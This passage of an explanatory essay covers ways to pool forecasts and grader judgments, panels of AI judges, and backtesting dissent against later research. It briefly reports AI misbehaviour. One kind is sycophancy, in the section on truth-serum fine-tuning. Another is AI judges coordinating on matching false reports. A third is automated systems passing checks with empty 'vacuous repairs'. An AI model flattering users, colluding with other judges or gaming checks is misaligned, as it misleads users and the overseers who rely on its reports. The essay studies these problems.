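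A record of past scores can then guide the pooling. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if judges' errors are independent, the best way to combine yes-or-no votes is to weight each judge's vote by ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), where *x* is the share of questions the judge gets right. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4, so one 90% judge can outvote five 60% judges. The tenth forecaster would still be outvoted if the other nine also had good records, because the formula treats their errors as independent when they aren't.

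Scoring rules also need a ground truth at some point, as Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) note in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*. But they don't need one for every question, because a proper rule stays proper if there is only some chance of a check, as Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. An evaluator could ask for forecasts on whether ten studies will replicate, then repeat one study and score the forecasts for it.

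### Extremising

Some forecasting teams extremise their pooled forecasts, which means pushing them further from 50%, often by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. If ten forecasters each had a different piece of evidence that favoured A by 3 to 1, their average would be 75%, but the evidence together would favour A by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. When people know different things, the average is much too close to 50%, and extremising corrects for that.

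In the ten-forecaster case, extremising makes the error worse. The average of 68% corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1. Squaring those odds gives 4.7 to 1, or 82%, but the evidence supports 23%. Raising the odds to a power above 1 never moves a forecast across 50%, so extremising always strengthens the side that the average already favours, which is usually the majority's.

### Contests and reputation

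A proper scoring rule encourages honesty in people who want the best expected score, but many forecasters would rather win. Suppose the ten forecasters compete for a single prize, which goes to the best Brier score on this one question and is split if there is a tie. If nine of them honestly report 75%, each expects 0.75/9 of the prize, or about 8%. If one of the nine reports 76% instead, that forecaster takes the whole prize whenever A happens, for an expected share of 75%. The others can reason the same way, so their reports climb towards 100%.

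Once they get there, a forecaster who still believes A is likely does better by switching sides. This forecaster thinks B has a 25% chance of happening, and a forecast of 0% would win the whole prize if it did. Staying with the crowd is again worth about 8% of the prize. A winner-takes-all contest can therefore reward forecasters both for exaggerating their beliefs and for dissenting insincerely. Scoring many questions together weakens these incentives, although a forecaster who is behind near the end still has a reason to gamble.

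Concern for reputation can push people towards the crowd. A client who must choose a forecaster before the event can only compare the forecasts with one another. If nine forecasters say 75% and one says 9%, the one may look incompetent. Paying for agreement has the same effect. Lehmann describes a game that pays two players if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

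Trying to match a good consensus can still help people who know little. In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, 1,284 people made forecasts under one of three payment schemes. Those paid more for matching a proven team's forecasts were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and more accurate than those with no incentive. But anyone who knew something the team had missed would have expected to lose money by revealing it.

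### The surprisingly popular answer

For many questions, such as which reading of a statute is best, no future event will settle the answer, so an evaluator can't build up a record of who tends to be right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking everyone which answer is right and what share of people will choose each answer. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

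The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is the state's most famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be in the minority. The yes vote turns out smaller than the average prediction, so "no," the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

Votes and confidence aren't enough to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues describe idealised versions of two questions in which people vote in the same proportions and with the same confidence, but the correct answers are opposite. The average predictions in the table follow from their model.

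| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

In the model, 67% of people say yes for Philadelphia, which isn't the capital, and 67% say yes for Columbia, which is. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would say yes, and if Columbia weren't, only 17% would. Everyone knows both rates for each city but not which one applies, so each person predicts a vote somewhere between them. The actual yes vote is therefore higher than predicted if the city is the capital and lower if it isn't.

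Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classed as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On items where respondents also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. The reduction in errors relative to majority voting ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge.

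The art results come closest to the ten-forecaster problem. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price for an unfamiliar piece, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from half to about a quarter.

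Later results are weaker. According to Lehmann, one team reanalysed the 2017 experiments and confirmed the findings, but in the team's own study the rule was not significantly better than majority or confidence-weighted voting. In three further studies it did little better than simpler methods, though the participants there scored barely above chance, so there was little knowledge for any rule to recover. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for legal and historical disputes, but they tested it only on questions whose answers someone could look up.

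On a small panel, small differences in the predicted vote can change the result. If the ten forecasters had to vote, nine would choose A and one would choose B. If they predicted on average that 95% would choose A, B would win as the surprisingly popular answer, with 10% of the vote against a predicted 5%. But if each of the nine expected two people to disagree with them, A would win.

### Pivoting

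Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, describe a related method for numerical estimates, called pivoting. People give their own estimate and predict the average of everyone else's. The predictions help to reveal what people know in common, and pivoting shifts the average estimate to give that shared information less weight. A simple version moves the average estimate away from the predicted average by the size of the gap between them. If all ten forecasters expected the others to average 75%, the pooled forecast would drop from 68% to about 62%, which is an improvement but still far from 23%.

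In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes a stronger correction. Lehmann reports that it beat several earlier versions on 8 of 12 datasets. The benefits seem to shrink outside the laboratory. Pivoting clearly improved estimates of a coin's bias in an experiment that closely matched the theory, but it reduced error by only about 1% in forecasts of college basketball games. The basketball forecasters were hardly better than chance, so this was a poor test, but it is still a reason to be cautious about relying on results from coin experiments.

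### Paying people for honest minority opinions

The surprisingly popular rule assumes that people say what they think. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had already proposed a way to pay them for doing so when nobody can check the answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts the share of people who will give each possible answer. A person who gives answer *k* then scores

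ln(*f*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *f*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *f*ⱼ).

Here *f*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, and *g*ₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is the logarithm of their ratio, so it is positive if the answer was more common than people predicted. The second term sums over every possible answer *j*, and *y*ⱼ is this person's prediction of the share who gave that answer. This term is zero if the predictions are perfect and negative otherwise. The positive number α sets how much accurate prediction counts.

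For example, suppose 20% of a panel supports a minority reading of a statute and everyone predicted 8%. Each supporter gets ln(0.20/0.08), or 0.92, from the first term. Everyone else gets ln(0.80/0.92), or −0.14. The second term is the same for everyone because they all made the same prediction. The minority therefore scores higher, whereas a scheme that rewarded agreement would have favored the other 80%.

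Prelec writes that the method "removes all bias in favor of consensus", since people maximise their expected score by answering truthfully even if they think few others agree. The proof assumes a very large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed. It also assumes that their opinions are independent draws from that distribution, that each person treats their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, and that they care only about their expected score. Under these conditions, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

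The guarantee covers only honesty, so someone who sincerely holds a foolish view still maximises their expected score by reporting it. The assumption of shared starting beliefs is also doubtful for philosophers or lawyers, who may disagree because they were trained differently. Lehmann reports that people in existing datasets often start from very different beliefs.

Little evidence shows that the scoring itself works. In most experiments, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn more but never explained the formula. Lehmann finds that this message reliably makes answers more honest, but it might do so even if the researchers paid everyone the same. In one trial, participants who were told this gave significantly different answers to four of seven philosophical questions. A follow-up with other questions found no effect.

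Peer prediction, another method of this kind, scores a person's answer by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose a journal editor knows that 20% of submissions are good, and that reviewers like 80% of good papers and 30% of bad ones. The chance that a second reviewer will like a paper is then 50% if the first liked it and 33% if the first disliked it. The editor can therefore treat the first reviewer's answer as a forecast with that probability, and use a proper scoring rule to score it against the second reviewer's answer. The first reviewer gets the best expected score by answering honestly, provided that the second reviewer is honest and the editor's figures are right.

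Peer prediction works for people who take their own reaction as typical, but informed dissenters often know that theirs is not. It goes wrong for a reviewer who likes a paper but can see why most colleagues will miss its point. If that reviewer thinks the chance of a second favourable review is only 35%, answering "dislike" brings the higher expected reward.

### Trying the rules on graders

Applying these rules to essays or legal memoranda requires graders who can predict how other graders will judge. In the earlier example, four of ten graders preferred the dissenting answer. The surprisingly popular rule would choose that answer if the panel had predicted, on average, that two graders would prefer it, but would choose the conventional answer if the panel had predicted five. Few graders have practice at this. The panel also has to be large enough to measure a small minority. A panel of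 two, the typical number of physicians per case in HealthBench, is too small to test a prediction that one grader in 16 will approve.

Graders can also coordinate. If every reviewer rejects every paper, their reports match perfectly, and peer prediction can pay them at least as much as it would for honest work. In an experiment Lehmann describes, online workers who repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game soon settled on false reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The game was unusually easy to exploit because the researchers displayed the payoffs and honesty took no effort. But professional graders who work together for months would have time to learn to do the same, and AI judges built on the same model might coordinate without any communication.

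Graders can manipulate the surprisingly popular rule in a different way. A grader who wants an answer to win can dishonestly predict that few others will choose it, so that its actual support looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues recommend defending against this with the truth serum's payments, which penalise bad predictions.

None of this protects against sincere contrarians. Suppose 6% of a panel wrongly believes that wages aren't taxable income and predicts that 10% of the panel will agree. The other 94% have rarely heard this idea and predict 1%. The average prediction is about 1.5%. Because the actual share is higher than that, the surprisingly popular rule selects the wrong answer, that wages aren't taxable.

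The tax protesters give the same pattern of answers as the people who knew about Harrisburg. Both groups know they are minorities, and both are larger than the rest of the panel expected. In theory, the rule avoids the mistake because everyone knows how many people would hold the view if it were true and how many if it were false. Real panels don't know this about a fringe belief, and no one can tell from the votes and predictions that the assumption has failed, so someone still has to read the arguments. A surprisingly popular answer is a poor reason to award the points, though it may justify asking for a second, slower review.

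### Panels of AI judges

Developers can ask language models as many questions as these rules require, including questions about how other models will answer. The main obstacle to applying the rules is that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure how far shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel provides about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Their main panel used five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Using models from different companies made little difference, since the errors of three Gemini models were about as closely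 correlated as those of models from different companies.

These three models were right 92% of the time on average on one benchmark, and their majority answer was right 93% of the time. On a second benchmark, about the safety of answers, they averaged 71% and their majority answer got 68%. An answer counts as an error if it disagrees with the dataset's label, so if all three models correctly identified something the labellers had missed, that would count as a shared mistake.

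Colombian law provides an example closer to professional work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers but that no pooling rule can extract them without an answer key. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because 15 random guessers would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time on questions with four options. The best model's lead over the majority is better evidence that voting lost real knowledge.

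Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule in *Consensus is Not Verification*. Five open-weight models answered yes-or-no or true-or-false questions 25 times each and predicted how language models would vote. The researchers compared the rule with majority voting and three other ways of weighting the votes. None of these methods was consistently more accurate than taking a single answer. The rule needs voters who can predict the vote, and the models were much better at this than at identifying the truth. But it also needs some voters who know the right answer and expect the majority to get it wrong, and there were rarely any among the models.

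One of the study's results is hard to interpret. According to the main text, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. But according to the appendix, the surprisingly popular rule brought large gains on the same benchmark. Even if the main text is correct, almost any rule based on models' opinions would do badly on this exam, because its creators selected questions that leading models had got wrong.

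Ai and colleagues also conclude that surprisingly popular voting is no better than majority voting for language models, but for nearly the opposite reason. They prove that the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting. In their main proof, they assume that models make independent errors and do no worse than chance, and they shuffle the answer options so that none starts with an advantage. This leaves little of the shared bias that the surprisingly popular rule is meant to correct. A larger average lead also doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. They propose an inverse rule that did better than majority voting in their tests, but a rule designed for panels with little shared bias seems a poor choice for finding sound dissent.

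Agreement between models works better in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the researchers used agreement with other models to choose among them. This was the best method they tested, apart from one that knew the answers, and they attribute its success to less correlated errors. A hard mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so wrong solutions can differ from each other while correct ones agree. On AIME, a difficult school contest, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when the most common answer was wrong, it made up only 20% to 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% to 87% on an easier set. A legal question with two possible outcomes has only one wrong answer, so all the models that get it wrong will agree with each other.

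The evidence on AI forecasting panels is also discouraging, though dated. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried several pooling methods on 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, and every method performed at about the level of chance. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, is well behind current systems. Pooling also can't help if none of the models has any information about an event.

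People could add evidence that another model wouldn't. Earlier results on peer review give some reason to expect this, since AI scores tracked one another much more closely than they tracked human scores. None of these panel studies included people, so the nearest comparison is Hossain and colleagues' mixture of leading and small models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. On the first benchmark, though, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models from different companies, so a new panel member has to be accurate as well as different.

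Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted answers to choose the pooling rule. When they applied this method to eight new datasets on factual accuracy, it selected plain majority voting every time. Special rules may be worth using only on the unusual questions where most judges are wrong, and trusted answers to those questions are the hardest to get.

### Training a model to resist its user

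Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They give a model a true-or-false question along with the user's opinion and sample 64 responses. Each contains an answer and a prediction of how common the answer "true" will be. The truth serum scores the responses against one another, so the method doesn't need the correct answers, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

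In a sufficiently large group, a sycophantic answer provably has a lower expected score than an honest one, if the responses behave like Prelec's ideal respondents and their predictions are accurate. In a 100-question test of a small model, SmolLM3-3B, the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% after. Accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

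Other models benefited less. Of five tested, three showed no significant improvement on these questions, although one of the three had started out much less sycophantic. The training also used about 80 times as much compute as a simpler method that relied on correct answers and worked slightly better.

The truth serum may not work for the reason its theory gives. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full score, which the proof doesn't explain. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to almost everything. The contrarian problem also reappears early in training. Until the predictions become accurate, a bloc of responses that side with the user can look surprisingly common and earn a reward. Sycophancy rose temporarily in four of the five runs that used truth-serum scores.

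A model that sticks to its own view under pressure from one user may not be willing to depart from expert consensus. If it learned the consensus in training, the method would help it defend the consensus, even against a user with a sound objection. Mytsyk and colleagues say their reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

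## Can disputes that were later settled serve as tests?

Dissent is much easier to grade once we know who was right. An evaluator can take an old dispute with a known outcome, show an AI system only what people knew at the time, and see which side it favours. The result means more if a proof settled the dispute, because a proof holds whatever experts think. A newer poll of experts only replaces one consensus with another.

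### A conjecture that AI refuted

3-SAT is a logic puzzle made up of clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and at least one must hold. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* assignments, so 20 variables give about a million and 40 give about a trillion.

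In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It held that for some number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives examples of results that researchers built on ETH in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One example concerns the problem of finding *k* people in a network of *n* who all know one another. Checking every group of *k* takes roughly *n*^*k* steps, and ETH implied that no method could do much better.

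On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted ETH. The number of steps in the new algorithm is roughly 2 to the power of a constant times *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.75 when *n* is 2^64 and still about 0.06 when *n* is 2^65,536. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an algorithm that an internal research version of Claude had discovered. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

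Before the refutation, most specialists seem to have believed ETH. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had drafted a post about two years earlier that called the hypothesis "widely believed" and said he believed it too. He published the draft after the refutation, as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reason was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. Fortnow had been more guarded about a stronger version of the hypothesis, which was refuted along with ETH. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the same blog, he wrote that nobody could be completely confident of it but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. Two experts are not a survey, but their posts show what a rubric writer would have heard from specialists at the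 time.

A 2025 rubric on the difficulty of 3-SAT would probably have given points for citing ETH and deducted them for claiming a faster algorithm. By that standard, the refutation was wrong. A grader would have had good reason to be suspicious, since most people who claim to have overturned a famous conjecture have made a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such claim in 10,000 is sound, and that a referee correctly judges 95% of both sound and unsound proofs. A proof the referee approves then has only about a 0.2% chance of being sound. If a proof checker accepts every sound proof and only one unsound proof in a million, a proof it accepts has about a 99% chance of being sound. A checker this reliable lets an evaluator credit a very unlikely claim without crediting the thousands of failed ones.

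### What a proof check leaves out

Lean checks a proof that ETH is false by the same rules as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its authors intended. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time.

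Szeider also calculated that even the better of the algorithm's two versions just tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm has no practical use. Its importance is theoretical, and people have to judge that for themselves. Fortnow points out that problems shown to be hard by assuming ETH may still be hard, and that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Gasarch's post describes an even narrower improvement. Experts believed that finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps, but Anthropic has an algorithm that takes about *n*^1.9992. Ignoring constants, that saves about 1% on a list of a million numbers, but it refutes the conjecture as fully as a larger saving would.

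A correct proof may also give its readers no insight. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he checked every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels each work by how well people understand it, and the label for this paper is "some parts".

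Automated systems can even pass a check with an empty result. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes the "vacuous repair", in which a system weakens a failed conjecture until it is trivially true. The notation and subject stay the same, so the new version can look like a success. The paper demonstrates a similar problem in physics. A good simplified model of a complicated system should predict its own future without the full details. A model that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

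The researchers added a test of whether the simplified model preserves measurements they had chosen in advance. This test rejected the empty model on all 129 systems. On 24 artificial systems with known answers, the two tests together accepted all 24 genuine simplifications and none of the 72 empty ones. This matters for new ways of describing a problem, which often have no theorem to prove but can still earn credit if they have consequences that could turn out to be wrong. However, the researchers built the artificial systems themselves, and on the 129 chaotic systems their method never found a useful simplification that passed both tests.

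### Letting later research decide

Few disputes in law, philosophy or most sciences end in a proof, so evaluators need another way to decide who was right. In a backtest, they give a system only what was known at a past date and score it by what happened later. Mao (2026) adapts this method to research questions in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*.

The evaluator chooses a cutoff date, gives the system only papers published before it, and freezes the system's questions before anyone looks at later papers. Software then finds the eight later papers closest in meaning to each question. A judge uses these papers to decide whether researchers answered the question, partly addressed it, raised it themselves without resolving it, or ignored it. The judge separately records whether later work supported or refuted the question's premise. A refuted premise counts as a success,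 because the system had picked out a published conclusion that was wrong.

Mao describes the first trial in a companion paper, *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026). The trial used 2,512 papers from before 2021 on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, and 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026. The system looked for published claims that seemed to conflict or that rested on a single dataset. A human reviewer examined 16 of the top-ranked pairs of seemingly conflicting claims and found only one real contradiction, over whether the winds on one planet blow at about 8 or 1.7 kilometres per second.

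The system produced ten questions. Later papers engaged with all of them, answering two, partly addressing seven and leaving one open. One of the answered questions was whether a planet really had surprisingly little water or only appeared to because of the method of analysis. Three later analyses found a normal amount.

A larger test against 5,754 later papers shows that ten out of ten is not an impressive score. Later papers engaged with 73% of the questions that software made by filling in templates at random, and with 96% of those that a language model wrote when just asked for research questions. At the 96% rate, a set of ten questions would get a perfect score about two times in three. The harder outcomes separated the methods better.

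| How the questions arose | Answered by later papers | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Random templates | 11% | 0% |
| Language model alone | 15% | 0% |
| Structure of the published evidence | 39% | 13% |

The language model's questions were the closest in wording to later papers, but researchers answered barely more of them than of the random questions. The model's questions seem to have reflected which subjects would be popular, but not which claims were weak. The method that started from the evidence did better at all four cutoff dates Mao tried, from 2010 to 2024, including the one for which the later papers were published after the model's training data ended.

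These percentages depend heavily on who assigns the labels. Two people who labelled the same 90 items agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while leading AI models agreed with one another at 0.60. Checking only whether the models agreed would have made the labels look much more reliable than they are. The comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the percentages because they came out in the same direction under three judges.

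### Attention is not vindication

The larger problem is that the score depends on what other scientists later chose to study. Mao acknowledges this and treats attention as a measure of only one aspect of a question's value. Attention is an awkward measure for dissenting work. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A backtest with a cutoff in 1865 and a window of 30 years would have marked his question as ignored. Scoring by attention rewards agreement with the consensus a few years after the cutoff, so a system can do well by guessing what will become fashionable.

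Refuted premises are a better sign of sound dissent, because they are published claims that were later found to be wrong. But that finding still depends on later papers, and a field that never re-examines a claim will never refute it. The system also only has to question whether a claim is true; it doesn't have to take a position or argue for one.

People can also add later knowledge to a backtest by accident. One of the ten questions in the first trial asks whether James Webb Space Telescope observations have confirmed pre-launch predictions. The telescope launched in December 2021, almost a year after the cutoff, so nobody could have asked the question in that form in 2020. Mao reports that an editor reworded one question for the historical test, and this may be the one. The change may have been harmless, but it shows how easily someone who knows what happened can improve a question without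 meaning to.

Scoring questions against papers that haven't been published yet solves that problem, because no person or model can remember those papers. In August 2026, Mao froze another 200 questions, from four different methods, and will score them against papers from 2027 to 2030. The results won't be available until 2031, when people may no longer care how the systems of 2026 performed.

### Models that have read only old text

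A modern language model's training data includes the outcomes of most old disputes, so an evaluator can't hide them by limiting which papers the model is shown. One remedy is to train a model from scratch only on text written before the dispute was settled. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving a model only what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. People often call this the Einstein test.

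Existing models of this kind are too weak to take this test. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one called TypewriterLM and compared it with others, including Talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, and Michael Hla's GPT-1900. The table gives their scores on ARC, a set of school science questions. Most have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

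| Model | Text ends in | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

The questions are in modern English, which may make the older models look worse than they are. Still, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder set. If a model this weak fails to anticipate relativity, the idea could nonetheless have been within reach in 1900.

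The supply of old text limits how much stronger these models can become. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words), almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library and only about 0.1% from Royal Society papers. The collection is also in English, whereas Einstein published in German. A better collection would create a different problem. Einstein had already published his central idea about gravity in 1907, that its effects are locally the same as those of acceleration, so a model trained on all the physics from before 1911 would start with part of the answer.

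Keeping modern knowledge out of a model trained on old texts takes a lot of work. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue entries and notes by later editors, and Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove them. They mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Teaching a model to answer questions can also let modern ideas in, because developers usually use answers or feedback from modern models. Luo and colleagues allowed answers to use only words from a passage written before 1913 and from a short list that included words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

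To test whether this had worked, the team collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability each model assigned to the description and date of each one. The models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's probabilities stayed fairly flat over the whole period. This is good evidence that the cutoffs are real on average, but weaker evidence for any particular dispute, because one stray page in the training text could reveal the answer without noticeably changing the average.

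Talkie can name the US president in 1936, although its training text is supposed to end in 1930. Luo and colleagues count this as leakage, and they are very probably right. But Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a well-informed person might have guessed his name. A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model saw it in training or worked it out. If a future model produced general relativity from text that ended in 1911, its developers would have to search the training data for any trace of the theory before crediting it with the discovery.

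### Hiding the names

Disguising the dispute is an easier way to stop a model from using its memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a small test of this with a 20-billion-parameter open-weight OpenAI model. The model received two rival accounts of the same observations and had to identify the reinterpretation, roughly the one that makes the same predictions with fewer assumptions. This is close to asking which theory won, but not quite the same.

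The test used five episodes, three from history and two that the researchers invented. Each appeared with its real names, then with meaningless labels in place of the names, and finally with the labels but without statistics on how well each account fitted the data. The model answered 12 times in each condition, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
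|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as if it was remembering rather than judging. The quasicrystal result is consistent with this. Linus Pauling, who had two Nobel Prizes, insisted that the new crystals were ordinary ones grown together. The model chose the correct side every time when it could see what the dispute was about, and did no better than chance when it couldn't.

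The model's accuracy fell even further on the invented episodes, from 83% to 25%, although it can't have memorized how they ended. Replacing names with labels must therefore have removed something else the model needed. A physicist would also find it harder to assess a theory in which "mass" and "speed" had become "X7" and "Q2". Overall, accuracy probably dropped both because the model could no longer recall outcomes and because the labels removed meaning, but this test can't show how much each contributed.

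A disguise can also hide too little. In the relativity episode, the model was right every time because it could recognise the formula (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), whatever the symbols were called. Without that episode, its disguised score would have been about 35%. The 60 answers in each condition are 12 repeats of only five questions, so they provide much less evidence than 60 separate disputes would. The researchers don't claim that the result extends beyond these five, and a larger model might reason better about disguised disputes or recognise them more often.

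Evaluators can avoid having to disguise a dispute by using results that came out after a model's training ended. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this for materials science and genetics in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, counting how often models produced the exact chemical formula or DNA change that appeared in later data. Recently settled disputes can work the same way. If a model's training data stopped in September 2026, it doesn't include the finding that ETH is false, so an evaluator could give the model the proof and see whether it follows the argument or keeps to the textbook view. Each dispute works as a test only until the next generation of models is trained on data that includes the outcome.

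### Dissents that lost

People remember dissenters who won, so anyone listing famous scientific dissents will think of Marshall and Warren on ulcers before Duesberg on AIDS. Legal dissents have the same problem, since the ones in textbooks are mostly those that later courts adopted. A test made only of dissents that won rewards a system for siding with every dissenter.

Suppose three AI judges assess 100 old dissents, 10 of which turned out to be right. The first always backs the dissenter, the second always backs the consensus, and the third correctly judges 80% of the successful dissents and 80% of the failed ones.

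| Judge | Score on the 10 winners | Score on the 90 losers | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the dissenter | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Always backs the consensus | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Weighs each case | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a test includes only disputes that the dissenters won, a judge that always sides with the dissenter scores highest. Adding failed dissents in realistic numbers fixes this, but failures then make up most of the test, so a judge that always sides with the consensus scores highest. A judge that evaluates the arguments scores highest only if the evaluator scores successful and failed dissents separately and gives weight to both scores.

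Gasarch's post shows how a sample can mislead. He lists four conjectures he had believed. AI refuted three of them, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the fourth turned out to be true. A test built from these four would make received opinion in his field look wrong three times in four. But he wrote about them because they had just been in the news, so his list leaves out the many other beliefs that nobody had overturned that month.

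Uzunoglu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to count the failures too. They consider statements that a model's training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If a fraction γ of the model's statements of this kind are true, it produces γ / (1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood when half are true, and one per nine falsehoods when a tenth are true. A model can improve the ratio by keeping to safer statements, but then its discoveries will be closer to what people already know. Their example is Isaac Newton, who worked out the laws of motion and also spent years on alchemy and hidden prophecies in the Bible. A test that included only the laws of motion would not measure how often Newton's bold ideas were wrong.

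Failed dissents are harder to find than successful ones, because most have no written history and many were never published. An evaluator who relies on memory will probably collect the absurd ones, which makes the test too easy, because a judge can reject the claim that the Earth is flat without weighing any argument. A fairer method is to collect every paper from a given year that disputed some standard claim, and only then look up how each dispute turned out.

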